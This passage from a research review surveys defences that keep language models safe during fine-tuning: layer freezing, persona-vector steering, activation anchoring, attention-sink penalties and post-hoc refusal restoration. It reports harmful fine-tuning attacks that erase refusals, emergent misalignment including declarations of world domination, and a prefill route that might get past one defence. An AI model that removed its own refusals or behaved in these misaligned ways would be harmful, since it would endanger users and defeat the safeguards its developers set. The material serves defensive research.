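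| Method | What it selects | Overlap | Overlap without weights needed for ordinary ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Individual weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Individual weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Rows and columns | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | LoRA weights | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

SNIP's top 1% of weights in the smaller Llama-2 model had an overlap of 0.29 across the ten datasets. Two random selections of 1% would have an overlap of about 0.005, and ten would have almost none, so the datasets do lead to some of the same weights. But many of those weights also support the model's ordinary abilities, and excluding the top 2% for harmless instructions reduced the overlap to 0.18. A provider that froze the region found with one set of prompts would still be training many weights that it would have frozen if it had used another set.

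Agreement can also be misleading when the prompts are too similar. Nine of the ten datasets came from a single collection, and the tenth came from a different source. With SafeNeuron on Llama 3, adding the last of those nine lowered the overlap by only 3.3%, which made the regions appear to be converging. When the researchers instead added the tenth dataset last, it lowered the overlap by 23.7%.

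The layer method gave mixed results. With nine new sets of harmful questions, Li and Su's group again found a gap that opened in the middle layers, in nearly the same place as before. But they could not reproduce the refusal counts published for the second stage. The original counting code was not available, so they used GPT-4 as a judge, which agreed closely with human labels. The peak's location also depended on which harmless questions they used. For Llama 3, it came at layer 13, 16 or 28, while the published boundary was layer 12.

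Some of this failure may be due to the missing code. But a similar scaling test led Li and colleagues to choose layer 13 for LARF, just outside the published band. They tested only layer 11 and above, so they could not have found most of that band. The middle layers seem to matter for distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, but the methods place the boundary too inconsistently for a defender to know which layers to freeze.

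### Freezing more than half of the network

Lee and colleagues located refusal more directly, by testing where they could restore it. They attacked six safety-trained models of 7 to 14 billion parameters by fine-tuning each with LoRA on up to 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. They then ran the starting model and the attacked model on the same text. At one chosen layer, they replaced the attacked model's residual stream with the starting model's for the prompt and every token of the answer.

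If the attacked model refuses after this replacement, its later layers can still produce a refusal when they receive the right input. In Llama 3.1, replacing the stream at layer 12 restored refusals on at most 5% of harmful requests, while replacing it at layer 15 restored them on 77% to 91%. These results suggested that protecting the lower layers would protect refusal.

The group tested the idea by repeating the attack with the first 18 of the 32 layers (0 to 17) frozen. This is stricter than freezing a band in the middle. No trainable layer lies below the frozen layers, so for the same text the frozen layers compute exactly what they did in the starting model.

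Even so, Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 92–96% to 0–1%, about the same as in the unrestricted attack. The other five models lost their refusals too. As a control, the researchers froze the same number of layers at the top of the network to test whether the position of the frozen layers mattered. The table gives ranges over three training runs, and Llama Guard judged which answers were unsafe.

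| Model | Layers frozen | Refusals: before attack | Refusals: lower layers frozen | Unsafe: no freezing | Unsafe: lower layers frozen | Unsafe: upper layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 32 | 92–96% | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% | 96–97% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 16 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% | 89–92% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 17 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% | 84–88% |
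| OLMo 2 13B | 21 of 40 | 99–100% | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% | 89–96% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 32 of 48 | 97–99% | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% | 77–89% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 40 of 48 | 91–93% | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% | 92–97% |

Freezing the lower layers reduced unsafe answers, in some models by a lot, while freezing the upper layers usually had little effect. Across the six models, the share of answers that were neither recognisable refusals nor unsafe rose from 7% to 30%. Nearly all of these answers were fluent, and about two thirds contained a legal or ethical warning. For example, when asked for a program to steal company data, the frozen Llama repeated the request and added that it was illegal. This answer isn't a recognisable refusal but gives the attacker nothing useful, so the refusal rate alone understates the protection. However, the rate of unsafe answers was still far too high for a model in public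 use.

The result did not depend on LoRA. With full fine-tuning and layers 0 to 17 frozen, Llama again refused at most 1% of harmful requests. Lee's group also froze the exact bands that Shen Li's group had published for its four models. After training on 100 harmful examples, these models refused between 0% and 19% of harmful requests, down from at least 93%. The researchers could not clearly distinguish the published band from an equally wide band higher up in any of the four models.

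Lee and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and the original SPPFT results to the training data. They say the original tests used only backdoored or ordinary instructions, although Baek's slides also list openly harmful data. Every dataset in Lee and colleagues' freezing experiments contained harmful examples, so their results don't show whether SPPFT reduces safety drift from benign fine-tuning.

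### Where the damage went

Lee's group froze layers 0 to 17 of Llama, attacked it, and repeated the replacement experiment. Restoring the starting model's residual stream at layer 18, 21 or 24 brought back almost no refusals. Refusals returned only when the group restored it at layer 27 or 28, rather than at layer 15 as before.

| Layers frozen in Llama 3.1 | First layer where replacement restored refusals |
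|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| 0–5 | 15 |
| 0–17 | 27–28 |
| 0–23 | 29–30 |
| 0–27 | 30 or later |

In the other five models, this point was between two and nine layers above the frozen boundary. To see how that can happen, suppose a lower layer in a toy network produces a harm signal of 1 for a dangerous request, an upper layer multiplies the signal by 2, and the model refuses if the result is above 1.

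| | Signal from lower layer | Multiplier in upper layer | Result | Result with the signal restored to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0, refuses | 2.0, refuses |
| Attack on both layers | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.54, complies | 1.8, refuses |
| Attack with lower layer frozen | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3, complies | 0.3, complies |

Freezing the lower layer keeps the signal at 1, but training then lowers the multiplier instead. The lower layer seems like the one to protect because restoring the signal after the attack on both layers restores the refusal. That attack barely changed the multiplier because a larger change wasn't necessary.

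The replacement experiment identifies where one attack did its damage, but a different attack may do it elsewhere. Finding where a model computes a behavior does not show that protecting that place will protect the behavior. Lee and colleagues point to a similar result for facts, where the layer that tracing methods identify as holding a fact is not the best layer to edit to change it.

The size of the weight updates fits this account, because the attack made larger changes to fewer matrices. Across the different freezes in Llama, the total update shrank to as little as 55% of its unrestricted size, while the average update to each unfrozen matrix grew to as much as 1.57 times its usual size.

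Fine-tuning can undermine safety even when very few layers are trainable. When Lee's group trained only the bottom four layers, all six models refused no more than 32% of harmful requests, and between 50% and 95% of their answers were unsafe. This is direct evidence against freezing a middle band, because every published SPPFT band leaves those four layers trainable. In four of the models, training only the last layer cut refusals to 13% or less, though it produced fewer unsafe answers than the unrestricted attack. The larger OLMo model still refused at least 90% of harmful requests and gave no unsafe answers. Freezing all the other layers also leaves the customer only one layer to adapt.

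### When a freeze does help

Freezing worked much better against a few harmful examples. After training on five examples, the ordinary Llama model refused at most 5% of harmful requests. With layers 0 to 17 frozen, it refused 91–96%, about the same as before the attack. With the same number of upper layers frozen instead, it refused 16–24%. The protection held at ten examples but had collapsed by 25.

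The protection from freezing the lower layers varied between models. After fine-tuning on 25 examples with these layers frozen, the smaller OLMo model still refused 95–98% of harmful requests, but Tulu refused only 21–52% and Qwen 33–60%. The other two models provide little evidence that the position of the frozen layers matters, because freezing Yi's upper layers worked almost as well, and attacks this small failed on the larger OLMo even with no layers frozen.

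To test accidental contamination, Lee and colleagues trained Llama on 100 examples and varied the harmful share.

| Harmful share | Refusals: no freezing | Refusals: layers 0–17 frozen | Unsafe: no freezing | Unsafe: layers 0–17 frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–10% | 74–92% | 78–94% | 8–16% |
| 15% | 0–2% | 8–14% | 82–98% | 42–66% |
| 35% | 0–2% | 0–4% | 98–100% | 64–86% |

At 5%, the freeze preserved most refusals and still let the model learn the task. The loss on unseen task examples fell from 1.94 to between 1.52 and 1.56, compared with 1.44 to 1.53 without freezing. At the higher shares, the model learned the task about as well, but the protection failed.

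This protection against 5% contamination may not hold for larger datasets. Every mixture contained 100 examples, so only five were harmful. The frozen Llama model had also withstood training on five harmful examples alone. A dataset of 10,000 examples with the same harmful share would contain 500 harmful ones. If the protection depends on the number of harmful examples as well as their share, it could fail on the larger dataset even without a deliberate attack.

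## Can steering activations preserve safety?

A defender can act on a model's activations, either by adding a vector to them during training or when the model answers, or by penalising changes to them during training. This is an alternative to freezing layers, which fails when training can produce the same harmful answer through the unfrozen layers. In small open models, several of these activation methods have prevented or reversed most of the damage from fine-tuning, including emergent misalignment. However, a vector meant to change one trait can also change how often a model refuses harmful requests, and few tests of steering have measured this effect.

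### Extracting a persona vector

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits, in 2025, and Kaczér and colleagues used their method to extract one for evil. They gave a model the same questions under two system prompts, one telling it to be evil and one telling it to be helpful. A judge model read the answers, and the researchers kept only the questions where the model had behaved as each prompt asked. They then averaged the activations over the tokens of each answer and took the difference:

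$$e^{\ell} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h^{\ell}_{+}(q_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h^{\ell}_{-}(q_i)$$

Here $h^{\ell}_{+}(q_i)$ is the average activation at layer ℓ for the evil answer to question $q_i$, and $h^{\ell}_{-}(q_i)$ is the average activation at that layer for the helpful answer.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, one for the topic and one for malice. If the evil answers average (0.7, 0.9) and the helpful ones (0.7, 0.1), the vector is the difference, (0, 0.8). The topic cancels because both sets of answers respond to the same questions. Anything else that differs between the two sets stays in the vector. If the evil answers are also blunter or refuse less often, the vector will partly reflect those differences too.

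A defender can subtract the vector e while the model answers by replacing each activation h with h − αe, where α sets the strength. Preventative steering adds the vector throughout training, using h + αe, and leaves h unchanged afterwards.

### Why add the unwanted trait during training?

Preventative steering works for the same reason as inoculation prompting, but it uses a vector instead of an instruction. Adding the vector during fine-tuning makes the model more malicious, which helps it predict bad advice, so fine-tuning trains less malice into the weights.

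A simplified example shows how the amounts work out. Suppose the model fits some bad legal advice best when its activations have a component of 4 along the evil vector, and that this component is 0 in the starting model. Let w be the amount that training adds through the weights. A simple stand-in for the loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(w + \alpha - 4)^2,$$

whose gradient with respect to w is w + α − 4. Training stops when the gradient reaches zero, at w = 4 − α.

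| Steering strength α | Component during training | Component after steering ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | −2 |

The model fits the data equally well in every row, but the weights learn less of the trait as the steering gets stronger. If the vector adds more of the trait than the data requires, the weights learn to counteract it, and the model ends up with less of the trait than it had at the start.

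In this example, subtracting 4 after ordinary training would work just as well. But a real vector also carries other information, so subtracting it disrupts the model's other uses of that direction on every token it writes. Preventative steering probably does less harm because the finished model runs without an added vector, and its activations can stay close to those its layers learned to process.

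### What the steered models learned

Kaczér and colleagues tested preventative steering on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and four datasets that cause emergent misalignment. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with fine-tuning while steering with an evil vector at strength 5. The last column gives misaligned answers to questions from the same field as the training data.

| Training data | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Misaligned, same field |
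|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% → 0.1% | 19.0% → 3.4% | 51.6% → 51.3% |
| Bad legal advice | 25.3% → 1.0% | 22.7% → 5.7% | 22.7% → 3.9% |
| Bad medical advice | 19.8% → 0.2% | 11.2% → 1.9% | 51.7% → 29.7% |
| Bad security advice | 26.3% → 1.8% | 19.4% → 5.3% | 16.8% → 6.2% |

Steering removed nearly all of the broad misalignment and made the answers more coherent. It also stopped the model from learning much of the bad legal and security advice, but had no effect on how much it learned to write insecure code. I suspect that giving harmful advice depends directly on malice, while writing insecure code depends more on programming habits that the vector doesn't contain.

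Like the KL penalty, then, steering can block part of what the data teaches. Harmless tasks fared better. After training on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the steered model answered 48.8% correctly, compared with 41.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. (In a small reinforcement learning experiment, though, the evil vector kept the model from improving at maths.)

Steering can also help when the training data is true. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, studied what happens when a model learns new facts. Before training, the model has no more basis for stating a recent fact than a made-up one, so training it to state recent facts may teach it to assert things it doesn't know.

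Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 facts that postdated its training data, each rephrased as 20 questions and answers. Accuracy on newly worded questions about these facts rose from about 6% to 93%, but the model also hallucinated more. Subtracting a hallucination vector while the model answered brought hallucination back to its original level, as did preventative steering with the vector. Accuracy on the new facts fell to 37% with subtraction and 79% with preventative steering. Subtraction also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while preventative steering did not change it.

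This is good evidence that preventative steering does less damage than subtraction, at least for this trait. It still reduced the share of new facts the model learned by 14 percentage points, which a customer paying to teach the model those facts would notice.

Chen and Arditi also applied preventative steering while training on data that didn't encourage the trait: ordinary medical answers and answers the model had written itself. The model's evil score was already near zero and stayed there. Its sycophancy and hallucination scores fell from their starting levels to about zero, the overshoot expected from the simplified example. MMLU barely changed. A provider could therefore apply the same vectors to every customer's job without first checking which datasets are risky. But MMLU doesn't test refusals, so these experiments don't show whether steering changes them.

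### Removing a direction instead of supplying it

Vetter and colleagues list another defence against emergent misalignment, concept ablation, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed. It removes chosen directions from the activations during fine-tuning. For a direction v of length 1, the basic operation is

$$h' = h - (h\cdot v)\,v.$$

Setting the component along v to zero changes an activation of (0.7, 0.9), where the second number is malice, to (0.7, 0). Anything the weights add along v at that point can't affect the loss, so there is no gradient toward adding more. The defender doesn't need to choose a strength α, unlike in preventative steering, where too small an α leaves some of the trait in the weights.

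The model still has to fit the data. With the evil direction unavailable, training may settle on the narrow habit of writing insecure code, as the defender hopes, or it may find another direction that produces similar behavior. In a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, Vetter and colleagues found three separate features that each produced a different kind of misalignment: declarations of world domination, rigid rules about gender, and the rhetoric of mass mobilisation. A defender who removed only one of them might leave the others available.

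### Holding activations near their starting values

A defender can also add a loss term that penalizes changes in the activations during fine-tuning, instead of modifying them while the model runs. This is strictly a weight intervention, but like steering, it requires knowing which activations matter for safety.

Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) originally designed LDIFS for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*. After they fine-tuned CLIP to classify satellite photos, for instance, its image features became less useful for recognising other things. LDIFS penalises changes in those features, which greatly reduced this damage across ten tasks. Preserving only the last layer's features had not been enough, so they included earlier layers too.

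LDIFS did almost nothing against emergent misalignment in Kaczér's tests, and an experiment in *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) suggests why. Lu, Sha and colleagues trained a model on harmful examples while tightly limiting how far its activations could move. Between steps 120 and 480, the distance from the starting activations stayed at about 35, but the share of harmful answers rose from 12% to 59%. Learning a harmless task moved the activations further. Total distance is evidently a poor measure of safety, because a small movement in a harmful direction can reduce safety more than a large movement in another direction.

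They found the same when they limited the distance between the weights. From step 60 to step 600, that distance barely changed (0.90 to 0.88), but harmful answers rose from 8% to 73%. This is further evidence against relying on the plain distance penalties described earlier.

#### Anchoring the last step

Lu and colleagues' own method, Safety Bottleneck Regularization, penalises movement at only one place, the final activation before the model chooses a token. The model gives each possible token t a score by multiplying that activation by a fixed vector for the token:

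$$\text{score}(t) = h_{\text{final}} \cdot w_t$$

Training can change the earlier layers in countless ways, but to make "Sure" more likely than "I", it has to change these scores. The method therefore takes a few harmful prompts, called anchors, records the final activation for each in the starting model, and adds a penalty for moving away from it:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert h_\theta(x_k) - h_{\theta_0}(x_k)\rVert^2$$

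Suppose there are only two tokens, with the vector (1, 0) for the start of a refusal and (0, 1) for "Sure". A final activation of (3, 1) gives scores of 3 and 1, so the model starts a refusal with probability 0.88. If fine-tuning moved the activation to (1, 3), that probability would fall to 0.12. The squared distance between the two activations is 8, so the penalty would be 400 with λ = 50, the value used in the main experiments. The loss on the customer's data could hardly fall enough to offset the penalty.

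Lu's group trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on four tasks for 20 passes, with harmful examples making up 10% of the data. On average, the model gave harmful answers 70.7% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 5.7% with eight anchors, while average task performance was about 78% in both cases. In a longer test, the protection lasted for 50 passes. When harmful examples made up 30% of a dataset of film reviews, the model gave harmful answers 7.3% of the time.

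The position of the penalty mattered a great deal. The researchers moved it to different layers while training on film reviews.

| Layer with the penalty | 2 | 30 | 32 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 76.8% | 55.9% | 5.8% |

The penalty at layer 30 left only the two layers after it free to change, but training could still use them to produce harmful answers. Lee and colleagues similarly found that when layers were frozen, the damage moved to the layers above them. LDIFS may have needed earlier layers because it had to keep CLIP's features useful for many tasks, whereas the defender here only wants to preserve one decision.

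Even a single randomly chosen anchor reduced harmful answers from 67.8% to about 6%. In the final layer, other harmful prompts were closer to the anchor than harmless prompts were, with average squared distances of 2.5 and 6.8. One anchor can stand in for many prompts because the final activation mostly determines the next token, and the starting model begins nearly all its refusals with the same few words.

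It also means that the penalty mainly protects the start of the answer. An attacker who supplied the first words of a harmful answer might get past it, as with the shallow safety training that Qi, Panda and colleagues described. Lu and colleagues say that their method doesn't directly prevent jailbreaks, which change the prompt rather than the weights. Their main tests don't include harmless questions that sound dangerous. If those questions lie near the anchors too, the penalty could preserve or increase over-refusal. Since the anchors are harmful prompts, it isn't clear that the method would help with emergent misalignment, where the model gives harmful answers to innocent questions.

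### Changing where the model attends

In *Surgery*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) control a different kind of activation. A transformer's attention heads determine how much each token draws on the others. Many heads give most of their attention to a single token, usually the first, even when it means little. Researchers call this token an attention sink.

For each head, Liu and colleagues measure the average attention that other tokens pay to the sink. They subtract the value for refusals from the value for harmful answers to get the head's sink divergence, $d_h$. A head that gives the sink 0.6 of its attention on harmful answers and 0.5 on refusals has a divergence of 0.1. Their method, Surgery, adds the positive divergences to the loss:

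$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H}\max(0, d_h)$$

Only heads with a positive divergence add to Surgery's penalty, so a head at −0.1 adds nothing. Unlike LDIFS, Surgery isn't designed to keep the activations close to their original values. About half the heads in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had a positive divergence at first, and after training with the penalty more than 96% had moved towards the negative side.

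Across datasets with 0% to 20% harmful examples, Surgery reduced the average share of harmful answers from 23.1% to 8.4%. Maths accuracy was 68.7%, compared with 65.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. When all the data was harmless, harmful answers fell from 15.1% to 5.5%, so the method may also help when fine-tuning on harmless data weakens safety.

The evidence for the explanation is weaker. When Liu's group raised the harmful share of the fine-tuning data from zero to half in models trained with Lisa, the number of attention heads with positive divergence rose only from 553 to 580, out of about a thousand. That is a small increase to account for a change in behavior. Switching off heads with positive divergence after training made the model less harmful, which is better evidence that they contribute to the harm.

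Surgery's results also depend on its settings. With a learning rate ten times higher, the Llama model gave harmful answers 23.3% of the time and solved only 6.2% of the maths problems, although ordinary fine-tuning did nearly as badly at maths and gave harmful answers more often. Raising λ from 300 to 500 on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers, from 11.3% to 22.2%.

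### Correcting a model that has already changed

If a provider discovers the damage only after training, or receives a model that somebody else has adapted, it can still steer the activations while the model answers. Wang and colleagues did this with the ten features they had found in GPT-4o by picking the 1,000 that increased most during fine-tuning and testing each by steering with it. They limited the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. According to Kaczér and colleagues, steering with the ten features removed about 85% of the misalignment.

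Vetter's group tried this on four open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters. Training on bad medical, legal or security advice had made 17% to 35% of their answers misaligned. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, subtracting the feature behind the declarations of world domination cut the misaligned share to about 1% for all three kinds of advice. In some cases, it also worked to strengthen features that fine-tuning had suppressed, including features related to refusal and to the model's role as an assistant.

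Finding the right feature takes trial and error. Only a fifth of the selected features could cause misalignment in an aligned model, and a feature's change during fine-tuning didn't predict its effect. The features that caused the most misalignment weren't always good at removing it. Those in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to realign the models across all three fields, perhaps because fine-tuning had made those models misaligned in a different way. Steering with 50 random features per model almost never caused coherent misalignment, so the selected features' effects didn't come just from disturbing the network.

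#### Restoring refusals

Fine-tuning often preserves the model's internal distinction between safe and unsafe answers, so steering directions from the starting model may still work in the adapted one. *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes SafetyLock, a method that relies on this. SafetyLock trains a simple classifier on each attention head's output to tell safe answers from unsafe ones. It selects the heads with the most accurate classifiers (24 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model) and computes the average difference between each head's outputs for safe and unsafe answers. Adding these differences to the outputs of an adapted model's heads pushes it back towards refusing.

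SafetyLock cut attack success in fine-tuned models from 54.2% to 0.03%, while the share of requests they answered in a general test fell only from 99.4% to 98.1%. However, attack success was measured by matching phrases in the models' answers, so answers that avoided those phrases or were incoherent could distort the figures. The experiments included models with 70 and 123 billion parameters, much larger than those usually tested in this research.

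Adding the same vector to every token's activations is equivalent to changing a bias, a constant that a layer adds to its output. Zhu and colleagues offer this as another way to install SafetyLock. An activation intervention can therefore be made a permanent change to the weights, and the model then runs without special software.

*HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) reads the activations without steering them. A small side network, with 3% to 4% as many parameters as the main model, estimates from the activations whether a prompt is harmful. The system refuses prompts flagged as harmful and lets the adapted model answer the rest as it normally would.

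Each adapted model needs its own side network, because fine-tuning changes the activations. To avoid training one every time, the researchers fine-tuned a starting model on 18 datasets and trained a side network for each resulting model. They then trained another network, called a hypernetwork, to predict the side network's weights from the model's average activations on 50 prompts. The hypernetwork can then produce a side network for a new adapted model in a single pass.

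Aliev and colleagues tested HyperSafe on Llama 3 and Qwen2 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, after fine-tuning on 12 datasets not used to train the hypernetwork. HyperSafe reduced harmful answers from averages of 19–31% to below 1%, a lower rate than before fine-tuning. Average task accuracy fell by less than a percentage point, but Llama's accuracy on sorting news stories fell from 94.1% to 90.6%, possibly because the side network misclassified some stories about crime or war as harmful requests.

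HyperSafe may suit a provider that hosts many adapted versions of the same model. It can't do much about emergent misalignment, because it screens the prompt, and a misaligned model can give a harmful answer to a harmless prompt, such as a question about making money quickly.

### What else does steering change?

A persona vector contains every average difference between two sets of answers, so steering with it can change more than the trait it is named after. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Xiong and others and by Korznikov and others in which steering a model while it answered weakened its refusals. This could happen even when the steering had its intended effect.

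Tang's group checked whether preventative steering has similar side effects. They fine-tuned three open models on data that encouraged either hallucination or sycophancy, while adding the vector for that trait at one layer. They tried steering strengths from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25. The table compares attack success at strengths 0 and 3 on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Without steering, the fine-tuned models showed the trained trait 89% to 100% of the time.

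| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hallucination vector** | | | |
| Attack success | 61.0% → 22.0% | 72.3% → 4.4% | 91.2% → 6.3% |
| Trait at strength 3 | 94.6% | 77.3% | 70.0% |
| **Sycophancy vector** | | | |
| Attack success | 8.2% → 11.9% | 20% → 14% | 48% → 48% |
| Trait at strength 3 | 27.9% | 59.8% | 76.4% |

The hallucination vector had a much larger effect on refusals than on hallucination. Most of the fall in attack success came at steering strengths up to 1.25, where all three models still hallucinated more than 96% of the time. Coherence stayed steady or improved slightly, and MMLU scores varied by no more than 2.1 points across strengths. A developer who measured only hallucination, coherence and MMLU would have missed the fall in attack success.

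The training data probably explains much of this. Without steering, attacks on Llama succeeded 61% of the time after training on the hallucination data and 8% of the time after training on the sycophancy data. A hallucinating model answers questions when it should admit that it doesn't know, so the vector may contain a general tendency to answer instead of declining. If steering supplied that tendency during training, the weights would not have to learn it, and the model would keep more of its refusals. If so, the steering mostly prevented damage from the fine-tuning.

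The improvement was only partial. Llama's attack success rate fell to a low of 14.5% at strength 2.25, then rose at higher strengths. On unsafe requests from XSTest, another benchmark, the smaller Qwen model still complied about 25–30% of the time and the larger one 37–43%.

The steering also suppressed the traits less than in Chen and Arditi's experiments, where a strength of 1.25 returned hallucination to its starting level. Chen and Arditi steered every layer, while Tang's group steered only one, and the training data also differed. Tang's group chose the layer for the larger Qwen model by scaling up its position in the smaller one, so a different layer might have suppressed the traits more.

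With the sycophancy vector, the benchmarks gave conflicting results on whether the models had become safer. Llama's compliance rose by 3.7 points on HarmBench but fell from 8.5% to about 6.5% on unsafe XSTest requests. In the larger Qwen model, compliance on HarmBench didn't change and the score on StrongREJECT, which rates answers to harmful requests, fell from 67% to 61%, but compliance with unsafe XSTest requests rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single training run. Llama's rise on HarmBench could easily be chance, but chance is an unlikely explanation for the large, consistent falls of 39 to 85 points with the hallucination vector.

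## What do side-by-side tests show?

Most results so far come from the method's own developers, who also chose the model, the data and the judge. A few groups have tested several defences under one protocol. In the broadest comparison, carefully selected safe examples and preventative steering each removed about 95% of emergent misalignment from a small Qwen model, while a penalty on activation distance removed almost none. Smaller differences between methods are hard to trust because a fine-tuned model's measured safety also depends on the random seed, the test questions and the judge.

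### One protocol for data, weights and activations

The comparison that Kaczér and colleagues presented at ICML 2026 includes two changes to the data (added safe examples and an inoculation prompt), two penalties that act on the weights (KL and LDIFS), and steering with an evil persona vector. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 32 billion parameters with LoRA, for one pass over 5,400 examples of insecure code or of subtly bad legal, medical or security advice.

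To measure emergent misalignment, the researchers asked each model eight open-ended questions in three formats. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers, with the same cut-offs for alignment (30) and coherence (50) that Betley's group used. The researchers also asked 30 questions from the same field as the training data to see whether each model had learned the narrow bad behavior.

Three harmless tasks tested whether the defences block ordinary learning. Two were arithmetic with redefined symbols, where "+" might mean multiply, and answering questions about Faroese texts. In the third, a 3-billion-parameter model learned school maths by reinforcement learning.

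The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model, except in the last column. The first three columns show averages over the four misalignment datasets, and the arithmetic column shows the average over the three versions with redefined symbols. The strengths were 0.1 for the KL penalty, 1.0 for LDIFS and 5 for the persona vector, and the added examples amounted to 5% of the dataset.

| Method | Misaligned, general | Incoherent, general | Misaligned, same field | Redefined arithmetic | Faroese | Maths (RL) |
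|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% | 34.0% | 41.6% | 90.7% |
| Random safe examples | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% | 33.9% | 40.9% | 91.3% |
| Selected safe examples (Interleaving++) | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% | 35.7% | 40.3% | not tested |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% | 35.6% | 43.0% | 91.0% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% | 0.3% | 44.6% | 87.7% |
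| LDIFS | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% | 34.0% | 39.5% | not tested |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% | 35.3% | 48.8% | 38.3% |

The persona vector cut emergent misalignment by an average of 96.6% across the four datasets, compared with 94.3% for the selected examples, 91.5% for the KL penalty, 87% for random examples, 42% for the inoculation prompt and 2% for LDIFS. Nearly all these scores come from single training runs, so the order of the top few methods means little. The failure of LDIFS is much clearer, since it did no better at any of the five strengths tested.

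The inoculation prompt worked better on the 32-billion-parameter model than on the smaller one, cutting misalignment by about 80%. The group tried only one prompt, "You are an evil, malicious assistant", and earlier experiments showed that inoculation can succeed or fail because of small changes in wording. Selected examples worked somewhat less well on the larger model than on the smaller one, cutting misalignment by about 86%, but adding 20% instead of 5% increased the reduction to 96%.

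Kaczér and colleagues chose the strength of each method after seeing its results on these same questions, and a different choice could change the ranking. After training on bad medical advice, a steering strength of 1.5 gave 1.5% misaligned answers and 1.1% incoherent ones, and the model kept nearly all of its narrow bad behavior. Selected examples gave the same misalignment rate but 10.6% incoherent answers. With insecure code, however, steering at 1.5 made half of the general answers incoherent. No single strength suited all four datasets, and a provider would have to choose one before seeing the results.

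The tests also omit early stopping, a simple baseline that would show how much the more elaborate methods add. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that stopping training early usually avoided emergent misalignment completely and kept over 90% of the task performance. It worked for insecure code, which the models learned before they became broadly misaligned. With bad medical advice, the models learned the task and became misaligned at the same time, so stopping early meant losing some task performance.

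### Should a defence preserve the bad behavior?

Kaczér's group rates a defence higher if the model still learns to write insecure code or give bad legal advice. The group calls such narrow misalignment relatively harmless and uses it to test whether a defence blocks only the unwanted side effects of training. A fine-tuning service has to let customers teach a model behavior it wouldn't otherwise show, and a defence that suppresses one unusual behavior might also suppress others that customers have good reasons to want. Selected examples perform best on this criterion, and the group recommends them as the best method overall.

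A hospital might rank the methods differently. After training on bad medical advice with selected examples added, the model behaved well on other subjects but still gave misaligned answers to 52% of medical questions. Steering at strength 5 reduced that share to 30% in the smaller model, and from 64% to 3% in the larger one. Kaczér's group counts this reduction as a drawback of steering, but anyone who wants to remove the bad advice would consider it a benefit.

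The narrow score is also an imperfect measure of learning. The judge scored 14.6% of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers to coding questions as misaligned even after the model was trained on secure code, compared with 3.0% before any fine-tuning. The harmless tasks seem a better test of whether a defence blocks learning, because everyone agrees that the customer's model should learn them.

### Where defences blocked harmless learning

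The KL penalty almost completely prevented the model from learning redefined arithmetic, yet the model learned the Faroese task slightly better with the penalty than without it. This is probably because the arithmetic contradicts something the starting model is very confident about. The Faroese answers are passages copied from a text, and the model already has the skill of copying. Customers' tasks are probably more often like the Faroese task than the arithmetic one, but Kaczér's group considers how much the penalty would hinder real work an open question.

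The persona vector improved performance in Faroese too, and the improvement held over five training runs (48.9% with the vector, 40.7% without). The group doesn't know why, but suggests that the vector may reduce overfitting.

The results differed for reinforcement learning, where training on 1,000 maths problems raised accuracy from 66% to 91%. With the persona vector applied during training, accuracy stayed at 66% at strength 1 and fell to 38% at strength 5. Neither mixing in batches of safe examples nor using the inoculation prompt harmed accuracy.

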